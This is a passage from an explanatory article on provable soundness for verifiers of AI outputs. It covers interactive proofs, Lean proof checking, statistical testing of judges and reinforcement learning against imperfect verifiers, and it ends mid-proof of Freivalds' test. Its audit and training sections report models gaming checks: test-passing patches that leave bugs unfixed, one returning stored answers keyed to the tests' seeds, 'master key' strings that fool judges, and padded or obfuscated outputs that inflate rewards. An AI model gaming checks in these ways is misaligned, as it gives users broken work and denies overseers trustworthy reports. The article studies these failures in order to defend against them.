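# Provable soundness guarantees for learned verifiers of model outputs

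## What a verifier is and what a soundness guarantee says

A verifier is a procedure that takes a problem and a proposed output and accepts or rejects the output. Some verifiers also read supporting material, such as a formal proof or a reasoning trace, the steps a language model writes on the way to its answer. The prover is whatever produces the output and tries to get it accepted. A verifier is sound if it rejects wrong outputs no matter what the prover does. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s how to build sound verifiers by writing an algorithm and proving that it is sound. A learned verifier gets its behaviour from data instead, and soundness proofs for learned verifiers are rare.

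*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example. Bob, who is studying for an algebra exam, asks a language model a question he cannot solve, and the model answers 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can't infer from an average over many questions whether this particular answer is correct. He could ask for an explanation, but a model can write a convincing explanation of a wrong answer or a flawed explanation of a right one.

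Suppose the question was to find a solution of $x^2 - 40x - 84 = 0$. Bob can check the answer 42 by substituting it into the equation. This gives $1764 - 1680 - 84 = 0$, so 42 is right, and the check works equally well whether the number came from a language model, a friend or a random guess. Many of the questions people ask models have no check this easy, so developers use whatever verifier they can get.

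### Verifiers in use in 2026

An answer matcher compares the final answer with a stored reference answer, either character by character or with software that recognises 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. A test suite runs a generated program on chosen inputs and accepts it if every test passes. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof written in its programming language. All three are code-based checkers, meaning ordinary programs, whoever wrote them. The main learned verifiers are language-model judges, which read a problem and an output and return a verdict, and process reward models, which score each step of a reasoning trace.

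One project may need several kinds of verifier. The training set-up in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used exact string matching for one set of factual questions, an expression evaluator for mathematics, test cases for short programs, and a small language model as judge for medical and general-knowledge questions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division across the field. Automatic checks are used where an answer or a program's behaviour is enough to decide correctness, and learned reward models or judges are used elsewhere, though their scores "remain proxies for the intended objective". Models have also begun to write code-based checkers. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checkers, and the researchers audited a sample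 of the checkers' decisions but did not prove the checkers correct.

Much of the demand for verifiers comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which developers train a model by rewarding outputs that an automatic verifier accepts. The same verifiers also produce the accuracy figures on mathematics benchmarks, as *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out. During training the model is the prover, and training pushes it towards anything the verifier accepts, right or wrong. The model can therefore be the "untrusted prover" of the theory without any intent to deceive.

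### Completeness and soundness

The standard definitions come from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time exchanges messages with a prover of unlimited power, and the verifier may toss coins. Amit and colleagues adapt the definition to model outputs. Let $F^*(x)$ be the correct output for problem $x$ (they assume for simplicity that there is exactly one), and let $\langle V,P\rangle(x,y)$ be the decision of verifier $V$ after it has exchanged messages with prover $P$ about the claim that $y$ is the correct output. Completeness is the condition

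$$\exists P^*\ \ \forall x:\quad \Pr[\langle V,P^*\rangle(x,F^*(x)) \text{ accepts}] = 1,$$

and soundness is the condition

$$\forall P\ \ \forall x\ \ \forall y \neq F^*(x):\quad \Pr[\langle V,P\rangle(x,y) \text{ accepts}] \le s.$$

The number $s$ is the soundness error. Completeness requires only that some cooperative prover, the "honest prover" $P^*$, can get the verifier to accept every correct output. Soundness must hold against all provers, including those designed with full knowledge of how the verifier works.

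In both lines, the probability is over coin tosses during the exchange, not over a distribution of problems, and the bound has to hold for the worst problem and the worst wrong output. Soundness error therefore differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of a sample's wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. A verifier can have a false acceptance rate of zero on a million sampled outputs and still have a soundness error of 1 if there is one wrong output outside the sample that it always accepts.

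An example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows how a verifier can meet such a demanding condition. Given numbers $x$ and $y$ that share no factor, the prover claims that $y$ is not a square modulo $x$, meaning that no whole number's square leaves the same remainder as $y$ when divided by $x$. The verifier picks a random $z$ that shares no factor with $x$, tosses a coin in secret, and sends either $z^2$ or $z^2y$, reduced modulo $x$. The prover must identify which of the two it received. If the claim is true, $z^2$ is a square and $z^2y$ never is, so a powerful enough prover always replies correctly. If the claim is false, both messages are random squares with the same distribution, so the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim after $n$ rounds with probability $2^{-n}$, which is about one in a million for twenty rounds. The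 verifier has to trust only its own coin tosses and doesn't need to know anything about the prover's program.

Repetition shrinks the error here because the bound holds for each false claim separately. Repetition does not necessarily shrink the error of an arbitrary judge. If a language model accepts one particular wrong answer nine times out of ten, a majority vote over many runs accepts it almost every time. The judge in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* ran at temperature zero, which makes its output nearly deterministic, so a second run would mostly repeat the first verdict.

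Amit and colleagues also require efficiency, meaning that the verifier should take less computation to run than the honest prover. Otherwise it could solve the problem itself and compare answers.

### The verifier that rejects everything

A verifier that rejects every output provably has zero soundness error, since no prover can get a wrong output past it. But it is useless, because it also rejects every correct output. A soundness claim is therefore informative only alongside a completeness claim.

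*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) requires a valid proof system to satisfy $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$, where $\epsilon_s$ is the soundness error and $\epsilon_c$ is the completeness error, which bounds the probability that the verifier rejects a correct claim from the honest prover. A verifier that rejects everything fails this requirement because it has $\epsilon_s = 0$ and $\epsilon_c = 1$. A verifier that accepts every claim with the same probability $p$ also fails, since its errors are $p$ and $1-p$. To pass, a verifier has to treat correct and wrong claims differently. The requirement is still weak, since a verifier that never accepts a wrong output meets it even if it rejects 99% of correct ones.

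Completeness claims also differ in which correct outputs they cover. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) defines completeness relative to the traces of a "gold standard" reasoner, so the verifier may reject a correct argument that takes another route. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines completeness relative to one prover, whose write-up the verifier must accept whenever the prover's answer is correct. Kim and Lee deliberately leave the prover's accuracy out of the definition, because a model can fail on some problems while giving correct and checkable solutions to others.

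Completeness can fail in practice when a correct proof is too large to check on the available hardware. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read claims of computer-checked proof, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's machine ran out of memory, and the proof compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

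### Three strengths of guarantee

People use the word "sound" for guarantees of very different strengths. In this section, $h$ is a verifier, $\tau$ is an output (with any reasoning trace) and $D$ is a probability distribution.

1. *Average correctness*: the verifier is correct on average over a distribution of problems and outputs. In symbols, $\Pr_{(x,\tau)\sim D}[h \text{ errs on } (x,\tau)] \le \epsilon$.
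2. *Soundness on most problems*: on most problems, the verifier accepts no wrong output. In symbols, $\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{for all wrong } \tau,\ h \text{ rejects } (x,\tau)] \ge 1-\epsilon$.
3. *Soundness on every problem*: the verifier accepts no wrong output on any problem. In symbols, for all $x$ and all wrong $\tau$, $h$ rejects $(x,\tau)$.

For a randomized verifier, "rejects" becomes "accepts with probability at most $s$". Balcan and colleagues study all three for verifiers of reasoning traces. When the learner uses a random sample, their definitions allow a small probability $\delta$ that an unlucky sample makes the learned verifier miss its target.

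Ordinary machine learning delivers average correctness, which breaks down when the prover reacts to the verifier. Balcan and colleagues describe the obvious case, in which a model is told that step $i$ of its trace is faulty, replaces that step, and tries again until a trace passes. If the verifier accepts one wrong trace in a thousand, the chance that it accepts at least one in 5,000 independent wrong attempts is above 99%. The new traces also come from a different distribution than the one used to define $\epsilon$, so the one-in-a-thousand rate may no longer apply.

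Where the soundness guarantee holds, the verifier rejects every wrong trace, so a prover cannot get one accepted however many times it tries. On the remaining share $\epsilon$ of problems, the verifier may accept anything. The guarantee therefore protects users whose problems come from $D$, but it does not protect against an opponent who picks the problem or a change in what users ask.

Soundness on every problem, which the classical definition requires, does not depend on a distribution over problems. It also implies a bound for models that have only average-case guarantees. Amit and colleagues show that if a verifier with soundness error $s$ accepts a model's outputs on a share $\beta$ of problems, the model is correct on a share of at least $\beta - s$.

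The three are not simply ordered by strength, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound on every problem but fails average correctness wherever correct outputs are common. Hammond and Adam-Day describe the choice as one between training objectives. For a verifier of computer code, minimising the expected loss is meant to give a high probability of a correct verdict on new code, even if a prover could fool the verifier with some incorrect program, whereas minimising the worst-case loss is meant to give a low probability that any program fools it. They note that expected loss is by far the more common objective in machine learning.

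### What a soundness claim must state

Anyone who claims that a verifier is sound has to state five things:

1. the specification, which is the exact definition of a correct output;
2. the outputs and provers that the claim covers;
3. the error it allows;
4. the assumptions behind the proof;
5. the parts of the system that users must trust without proof.

A recent case shows what each item involves. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct.

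**Specification.** Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people had in mind. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n \ge 3$, that compiles but is false. In Lean, zero is a natural number, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Bob's algebra check has the same weakness. If the exam asked for all solutions of the equation, substitution would accept 42 and miss $-2$.

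The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class and recommends stricter checks for them. The checkers of the Riemann proof accordingly worked on an inert export, so harmful code in the source files could not affect them.

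**Error.** One of the checkers that accepted the proof, con-leche, comes with a theorem that it cannot accept a false proof, so its allowed error is zero. The interactive proof about squares allows an error of $2^{-n}$. For average correctness, the error is a pair, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, that is meaningful only for a specified distribution.

**Assumptions.** The Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to the check log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the theorem about con-leche assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites the result that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent together with infinitely many "strongly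 inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes that the usual axioms cannot prove to exist. Few mathematicians would worry about that assumption. Learned verifiers need a different kind of assumption. For their stronger guarantees, Balcan and colleagues assume realizability, meaning that the verifier class (the set of candidates from which the learning algorithm chooses) contains a perfect verifier. They also assume a supply of correct traces and a finite set of possible reasoning steps. It is hard to see how anyone would confirm realizability for a class of language models.

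**Trusted parts.** Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check all proofs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The kernel accepted it because of a bug, and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it because of a different bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the kernel's error to a missing check in the code and finds no flaw in Lean's theory. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the response, which was to build checkers with their own soundness proofs. The AI model Claude wrote one of these checkers, con-leche, and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. Users don't have to trust con-leche's own code, but they still have to trust the compiler and runtime it depends on, and the official kernel, which checked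 the consistency proof.

Lean's proof checkers have an exact specification and are backed by logical theory, whereas a language model judge has billions of fitted parameters and often no written definition of a correct output. Can a trained verifier, or one that a model wrote as code, be proved sound on every problem? Why do so few have such a proof?

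## What testing a verifier can and cannot establish

Most developers test a verifier instead of proving anything about it. They collect outputs whose correctness they already know, run the verifier on them and count its mistakes. From this count, they can derive a statistical guarantee of average correctness, which is enough for many purposes. The guarantee no longer holds once a prover starts to adapt to the verifier, as a model does during training.

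### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 wrong outputs at random from some distribution, and the verifier rejects them all. If the false acceptance rate on that distribution is $p$, a clean result has probability $(1-p)^{3000}$. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The largest rate that survives is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001,$$

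or about 0.1%. For other sample sizes $n$ the bound is close to $3/n$. A single false acceptance among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

A small sample gives only a weak bound. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how many of the programs that pass a coding task's tests are wrong by a stricter set of tests. For one task, only four sampled programs passed and none was wrong, which is still consistent with 60% of passing programs being wrong. (Zhang uses a two-sided bound; the formula above would give 53%.) To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester needs about three million wrong outputs, and the verifier must make no mistakes on them. The interactive proof about squares gets an error that small in twenty rounds, and its bound holds for every false claim, not just on average.

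The tester also has to know which outputs are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a study that collected a model's "wrong" answers and found that 16.4% of them were correct. Either the reference answers were incomplete or the comparison software had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. Labelling correct answers as wrong makes a verifier look worse than it is. Labelling wrong answers as correct is more dangerous, because it removes them from the sample of wrong outputs, and the verifier may well accept the same wrong answers that the labeller did.

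### Guarantees for language-model judges

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a guarantee for judges on the same kind of bound. Their judge reads a question and two responses, picks the better response and reports a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold $\lambda$, the judge abstains. To choose $\lambda$, they use a calibration set, typically 500 comparisons that people have already decided. They start with a very strict threshold, count how often the judge's confident verdicts disagree with the human majority, and compute an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate. Then they lower the threshold step by step and stop before the bound exceeds the tolerated rate $\alpha$. Their theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set,

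$$\Pr[\text{judge agrees with humans} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

An experiment on summaries set a target of 90% agreement and $\delta = 0.1$, and used a chain of three judges in which a stronger model takes over when a cheaper one is unsure. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method reached its target in 90.8% of the splits and gave a verdict on 55.7% of the pairs. GPT-4 without the option to abstain never reached the target. When GPT-4's threshold was set from the raw error rate in the calibration set, without a confidence bound, it reached the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

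With more than two candidates, the confidence score becomes less reliable. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stricter thresholds give higher agreement with people. For one 72-billion-parameter judge, 14% of threshold pairs were in the wrong order with five candidates and 34% with twenty, compared with about 50% for a random ordering. The paper's two-stage remedy first uses conformal prediction, a general method for turning scores into sets with guaranteed coverage.

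In the conformal stage, Li and colleagues record where the judge ranked the response that people preferred in each of $n$ calibration cases. They sort these ranks and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, which is position 1,351 for 1,500 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$. If that rank is 3, the judge's top three responses form the shortlist on every new case. The new case's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted order of all $n+1$ ranks, so the shortlist contains the human choice with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In the second stage, the judge picks one response from the shortlist or abstains, with a calibrated error of at most $\varepsilon$. Together the stages give agreement of at least $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$, which is 81% if both errors are 10%. The combined bound also assumes that shortlists are at least as reliable on confident cases as on the rest,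 which Li and colleagues support with measurements instead of a proof.

These theorems assume nothing about how the judge works internally, but they concern agreement with people, which is a substitute for correctness. They also require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others, and the judge still reached its targets in more than 90% of runs. The experiment did not include a chatbot trained to produce answers this judge would approve. If a developer trains a model against the judge, or samples many outputs and keeps the ones the judge rates highest, the new cases have been selected using the judge's verdicts while the calibration cases have not. The two groups are then no longer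 exchangeable, and the theorems do not apply.

### Retries and rare correct answers

Even where the test conditions hold exactly, a low false acceptance rate can mean less than it seems to. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong outputs. Over 100 independent wrong attempts, the chance of at least one acceptance is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

and 459 attempts bring it to 99%.

This calculation assumes the errors are spread evenly over problems. If the verifier instead accepts every wrong output on 1% of problems and none on the others, further attempts at the same problem don't help the prover, and the chance of a false acceptance stays at 1%. A test that draws one output per problem can't distinguish these two verifiers. Testers need many wrong outputs for each problem to find out which one they have.

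How far a user can trust an accepted answer also depends on how often the prover is right. Let $\pi$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $t$ the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the false acceptance rate. Then

$$\Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}] = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs ($t = 0.9$) and 1% of incorrect ones ($f = 0.01$). If a tenth of all outputs are correct, the fraction of accepted outputs that are correct is $0.09/(0.09+0.009)$, or about 91%. If a thousandth are correct, it is $0.0009/(0.0009+0.00999)$, or about 8%. The fraction changes even though the verifier and its test results are the same in both cases.

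The value of $\pi$ is low for hard problems, where a developer might sample thousands of attempts in the hope that one works. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, $f$ would have to be about nine in a million for 99% of accepted answers to be correct. To establish that, a tester would have to run the verifier on about 330,000 wrong outputs and see no false acceptances. If a verifier's soundness error is zero, every accepted answer is correct whatever the value of $\pi$.

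### Audits of answer matchers, test suites and judges

Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accept are correct, but the matchers accept on average 86% to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. The acceptance rate also depends heavily on how the matcher is configured. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, four set-ups of widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equal to the reference.

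The same audit also found a matcher that accepts any answer off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or larger, as a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand would. On a benchmark with mostly small answers, its average false acceptance rate would be close to zero, but its soundness error is 1 because it always accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000.

Test suites more often err by accepting wrong code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, in which each project's tests decide whether a model's patch passes. For 49 of these tasks, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. A second model then wrote scripts that compared each passing patch with the official fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs. When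 Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, the tests for 22.4% of the tasks accepted one that behaved differently from the official fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure averaged 57.8% over three runs. One passing patch set the required security variables only for the exact file names that appear in the tests.

A patch that differs from the official fix isn't always wrong, since a bug report may not specify all behaviour. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the shares to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacker's patches also needed checking. The June 2026 version of the audit put the share of tasks at 28.5%, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat. In the November revision, Rajan found that on three of the 14 tasks where Sonnet 4 had passing patches, the model had only resubmitted the official fix in some form.

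Rajan concludes that a rate of this kind describes the tests and the attacker together. This limits what good results can establish, as well as bad ones. For example, an attacking agent failed on all 61 tasks of a benchmark for scientific computing. If those tasks were a random sample of similar ones, the formula for clean samples would still allow the same attacker to succeed on up to 4.8% of all such tasks, and it does not bound the success rate of a better attacker.

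Learned judges tend to accept wrong answers too often, though there are exceptions. Gupta and Joshi cite one study on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Judges' errors are also easy to trigger. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced "master keys", responses that contain only a colon or a generic opening phrase and no answer. According to the survey, Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

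Training can fix a known weakness of this kind. The same paper's Master-RMs, which are judges retrained on truncated responses labelled as incorrect, accept master keys about 0.1% of the time. It is harder to know how many other weaknesses remain. *AdvJudge-Zero*, another study in the survey, used a judge's own output probabilities to find short strings that flip its verdict, then retrained judges on those strings. A fresh search found new strings with acceptance rates of 8.75% to 31%. Adding more judges gives less protection than their number suggests, because their mistakes overlap. On one panel, nine frontier models provided about as much independent information as two.

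### Training runs that exploit the verifier

An audit tests a verifier on a fixed set of outputs, but in reinforcement learning the outputs change in response to the verifier. When developers trained a model against a judge that accepted generic openings, 94.26% of the model's outputs ended up containing only the phrase "Thought Process:". In *AdvJudge-Zero*, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty answers, and the pattern was established within about 170 training steps. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31% in a run that used a process reward model to score whole answers.

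This kind of collapse is easy to see. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler case in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria a good answer should meet. A single judge set the reward by deciding which criteria each answer met. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers but had no influence on training.

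With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward rose steadily while the panel's scores levelled off. At regular checkpoints, the panel reviewed the criteria the judge had just begun to credit. In the medical run, the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% early on to 65% by the end. On science questions it rose from 63% to 75%. The judge often credited a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part, or a claim that the answer only implied. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

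Using a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, helped a great deal. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of new medical credits, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score kept improving to the end. The kinds of mistake stayed almost the same, but there were about one-seventh as many. Because the panel is also made of language models, these figures measure disagreement with stronger judges rather than the true error rate.

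Careful hybrid verifiers can fail in the same way. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for agents that work with simulated phone apps. It uses exact checks for items such as email addresses and a language model for free text. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. When the team used an early version as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, which confused the language model into accepting them. An extra check on style ended this exploit.

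### Seven degraded verifiers and one exact score

Most of these studies only estimate the true quality of an output, which makes the damage hard to measure. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. The task is based on authorization policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block an action by a software agent. Each case has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any prior violations, and there are 124,416 possible cases. A model has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it.

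There are few enough cases that a program can go through them all and list every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. Such a reason is a set of features that fixes the decision regardless of the other features, but no longer does if any feature is removed from the set. An explanation's true score is higher when it names the features in such a reason and leaves out irrelevant ones. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact verifier and against seven degraded versions of it. The exact verifier scored every output in every run. The model's true score was 0.731 before this training, and the table shows its final true score on policies it had not seen. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

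| Verifier used in training | What it rewards | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | All the relevant features and no others | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Any set of features that fixes the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Naming the relevant features, with no penalty for extras | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy | As exact, but misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
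| Stale | Correct reasons under a policy that lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | Features from the right group | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | As exact, but a language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier did the most damage, because the model learned to pad its explanations. In a typical late explanation it named eight features where three mattered. A list that long almost always determines the decision, so the verifier's score was 0.940 while the true score in the same run fell to 0.667. The recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour. With the outcome-only verifier, almost every output contained the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all outputs got the same reward and the model learned nothing.

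Noise at 15% per feature also pushed the true score below its starting point. Each explanation involves ten features, so about 80% of outputs had at least one misreading. But the verifier's reported score was lower than the true one, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen that something was wrong, whereas with the sufficiency verifier they would have seen near-perfect results.

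Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. The outcome-only verifier did so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the sufficiency verifier 21%. The coarse and stale verifiers had error rates below 5% and did little or no harm in training. The language-model judge was wrong in 9% of comparisons and did as well as the exact verifier in training, though in a single run. Comparing pairs of outputs, including padded ones, therefore gave useful warning of harm, but this test requires the true scores of the outputs, which are available in few fields.

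The researchers repeated the experiment with other software, another model and different settings. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the damage was clearly larger than the statistical error. But the loss relative to exact training was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 instead of the original 0.218. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

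### Why training often survives verifier errors

Other experiments suggest that verifier errors do little harm to some models. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Lv and colleagues (2025), who trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward and correct ones did not. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions.

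Zhang studied errors that occur naturally in a test suite and fixed the analysis plan in advance. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model were trained on the same 250 programming tasks. One was trained with the original tests, about three per task, which accept many wrong programs. The other was trained with a replacement suite of about 105 tests per task. After 400 steps, the copy trained with the weak tests had received 8.37 points more reward in training. On new tasks, scored with the stronger kind of test, it was 0.20 points behind, and the 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The weak tests did reward wrong programs, since the study's audit found that about half of the programs that passed them but failed the stronger tests were wrong. The rest had failed the stronger tests for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits.

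Simple algebra explains why random errors do so little. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong output with probability $f$ and rejects a correct one with probability $g$, whatever else the output contains. The average reward is then $f$ for a wrong output and $1-g$ for a correct one, and the difference is

$$J = (1-g) - f = 1 - f - g.$$

Common training methods compare each output with other outputs for the same problem, so only this difference matters. As long as $J$ is positive, correct outputs receive higher rewards on average, and the noise mainly slows learning. $J$ is 0.2 when 40% of rewards are flipped and 0 when 50% are flipped, and Lv and colleagues saw no learning at 50%. The condition $J > 0$ has the same form as Hammond and Adam-Day's requirement that the completeness and soundness errors add to less than 1, but uses average rates instead of worst-case ones.

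The algebra fails when errors depend on something the model can control. Imagine a verifier that is perfect except that it accepts any output containing a certain phrase. If the phrase occurs in one wrong output in a thousand, the false acceptance rate is 0.1%, and $J$ is 0.999. Suppose the model solves 60% of its problems. An output without the phrase then gets an average reward of 0.6, while an output with it always gets 1. Training therefore makes the phrase more common, and once every output contains it, the false acceptance rate is 100%, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

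In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarise, Egashira and colleagues planted flaws of this type in arithmetic tasks. When the verifier accepted any output containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time gave too little advantage over answering normally for the model to learn to use it. The damage depended on how much reward a trigger earned and how often the model already produced it before training.

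The weak tests in Zhang's suite accept a given wrong program every time, but each task has its own wrong programs, and no single trick works on all of them. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) examined whether it matters that the errors differ between tasks, using a very small model and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The wrong answer was different for every problem in some runs and the same for all 64 in others, so the verifier had the same number of errors in both cases.

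Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, that figure fell to 2.5%, and the model reached 97% accuracy. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the figure ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs, and accuracy reached only 84%. This happens because one set of parameters serves all problems. If a wrong answer is rewarded on only one problem, training on the other 63 pushes the model away from it, but if it is rewarded on all of them, training on each pushes the model toward it. Li and colleagues also found that repairs removing the same number of verifier errors led to accuracies that differed by as much as 38 points. They suggest that this may explain why earlier studies disagree, but an experiment on a model with about 100,000 parameters can't settle the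 question for large ones. The hypothesis does fit the contrast between Zhang's test suite and judges that accept the same phrase on every question.

Many practitioners can therefore reasonably do without a proof. They want a better model, and they measure it on separate tasks. Scattered false acceptances do little harm, and if the model learns to exploit a pattern of them, practitioners can often patch the verifier and restart training, as in *Gaia2*. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, retraining the judge on known trigger strings prevented all eight of the collapses caused by false acceptances, even though new strings could still fool it. A proof would require a specification and perhaps years of work, and it might improve the trained model by less than a point.

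That reasoning depends on conditions that may change. Zhang's result covers models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 steps, and Gupta and Joshi count only a handful of trained models above 32 billion parameters in the literature. They also cite an experiment in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong outputs but only 17% of a strong model's. Anyone who relies on tests has to repeat them as the prover improves.

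It also doesn't help people who act on a single output. An error that averages out over a training run is still an error on Bob's exam. Rajan found an example in the data behind SWE-agent-LM, an open coding model. One patch checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. It passed every test, but any user who ran the code with another seed would have hit the original bug.

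## Writing a sound checker by hand and training a model to satisfy it

Someone who acts on a single output needs a guarantee that covers that output. The most dependable way to get one is for a person to write the verifier as an ordinary algorithm, prove it sound, and use machine learning only for the prover. If training goes badly, the verifier accepts fewer of the model's answers but still rejects the wrong ones.

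### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Suppose a prover receives two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ and returns a matrix $C$, claiming that $AB = C$. The verifier could multiply $A$ and $B$ itself, but the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. The fastest method known in 1977 took about $n^{2.81}$ operations, according to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016). In that year Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that takes about $n^2$:

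1. Choose a random vector $r$ with $n$ entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute $Br$ and multiply the result by $A$. Separately, compute $Cr$.
3. Accept if $A(Br) = Cr$, and reject otherwise.

The test only multiplies matrices by vectors. For $n = 1{,}000$, it needs about three million multiplications, while computing the full product by the schoolbook method needs a billion.

A correct $C$ always passes, because $A(Br) = (AB)r$. A wrong $C$ passes with probability at most 1/2, and Rao (2024), in *Lecture 13*, gives a short proof. Let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has at least one nonzero entry, say $d_{ij}$. The test accepts only if $Dr = 0$, and the $i$-th entry of $Dr$ is

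$$d_{ij}r_j + \sum_{k \neq j} d_{ik}r_k.$$

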